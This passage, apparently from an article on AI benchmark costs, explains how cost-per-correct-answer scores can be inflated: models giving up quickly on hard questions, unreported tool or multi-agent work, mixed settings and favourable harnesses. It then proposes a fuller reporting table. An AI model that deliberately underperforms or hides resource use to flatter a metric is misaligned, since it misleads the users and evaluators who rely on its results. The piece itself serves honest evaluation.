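### How to improve a cost score without improving the model

A developer can raise correct answers per token by having the model give up quickly on hard questions. Suppose a model gets all of 50 easy questions right with 1,000 tokens each, and 20 of 50 hard ones right with 10,000 tokens each. It gets 70 right answers from 550,000 tokens, or 0.13 per 1,000 tokens. If it instead writes a 100-token wrong answer to every hard question, it gets 50 right answers from 55,000 tokens, or 0.91 per 1,000. The ratio is about seven times higher, even though the model gets 20 fewer questions right. ARC-AGI-3 scoring prevents this, because a model that skips the last level of a five-level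 game can't score more than 66.7% on that game.

Another way to lower a token count is to move work out of the model's output. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, cites research on ARC-AGI-3 in which an agent kept its history in an external log and looked up only the parts it needed. The agent used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than specialised harnesses with similar scores. In that harness, Astra also wrote its own programs, including a maze solver and a tool to predict the movements of patrols. Running these programs takes computing time but adds no output tokens or game actions. This is often a better way to work, and the lower token count misleads readers only if the report leaves out the resources the programs used. The same applies to work done by other agents. Counting only the agent that completed the Navier–Stokes proof could understate the resources used in the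 search by a factor of thousands.

A seller can also combine figures from different settings or tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at its highest setting and cost $1.42 per task at its lowest, but no customer can get both at once. Honest summaries can also mix figures in this way. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 next to a cost of $4 per task from the Artificial Analysis index.

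A favourable set-up can change both score and cost. OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The score per token rose about 17-fold with no change to the model. OpenAI reasonably argues that its own products use these settings. Still, the higher score doesn't support ranking Sol above Claude Opus 5, whose 30.2% came from the official harness.

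Some apparent savings take up someone else's time. For example, a developer who penalises length in training can make a model cheaper to run but leave reviewers with less informative traces. A table of prices and tokens would not show that effect on reviewers.

### A minimum report

A report that lets users make their own choice needs accuracy, the distribution of output tokens, the truncation rate, the price and its date, the effort setting and the results of repeated runs. The invented models A and B, each with 80 right answers out of 100, had identical rows in an accuracy table. A fuller report on them might look like this:

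| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of five runs | 80% | 80% |
| Lowest and highest run | 78% and 82% | 76% and 84% |
| Output tokens per question, average | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Output tokens, median | 800 | 6,000 |
| Output tokens, 95th percentile | 2,500 | 32,000 |
| Truncated at 32,000 tokens | 0% | 8% |
| Output cost per question, at December 2026 prices | $0.01 | $0.10 |
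| Effort setting | Medium | High |
| Tools and other agents | None | None |

A customer can use the distribution to set a budget, since Model B's typical answer is much shorter than its average but about one in twelve reaches the token limit. The truncation rate shows that 8 of its 20 misses per hundred were unfinished runs, so it was right on 87% of the questions it finished. A tester also has to state the token limit, because it can differ between models. Artificial Analysis, for instance, gives each reasoning model the maximum its developer allows. If the tester reports both the token count and the price, readers can recalculate the cost when the price changes.

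Repeated runs are the hardest item to afford. Five runs of Astra at its cheapest ARC-AGI-3 setting would cost about $87,000. A tester who can't pay for that can repeat a random sample of the tasks and publish how much the scores and token counts vary.
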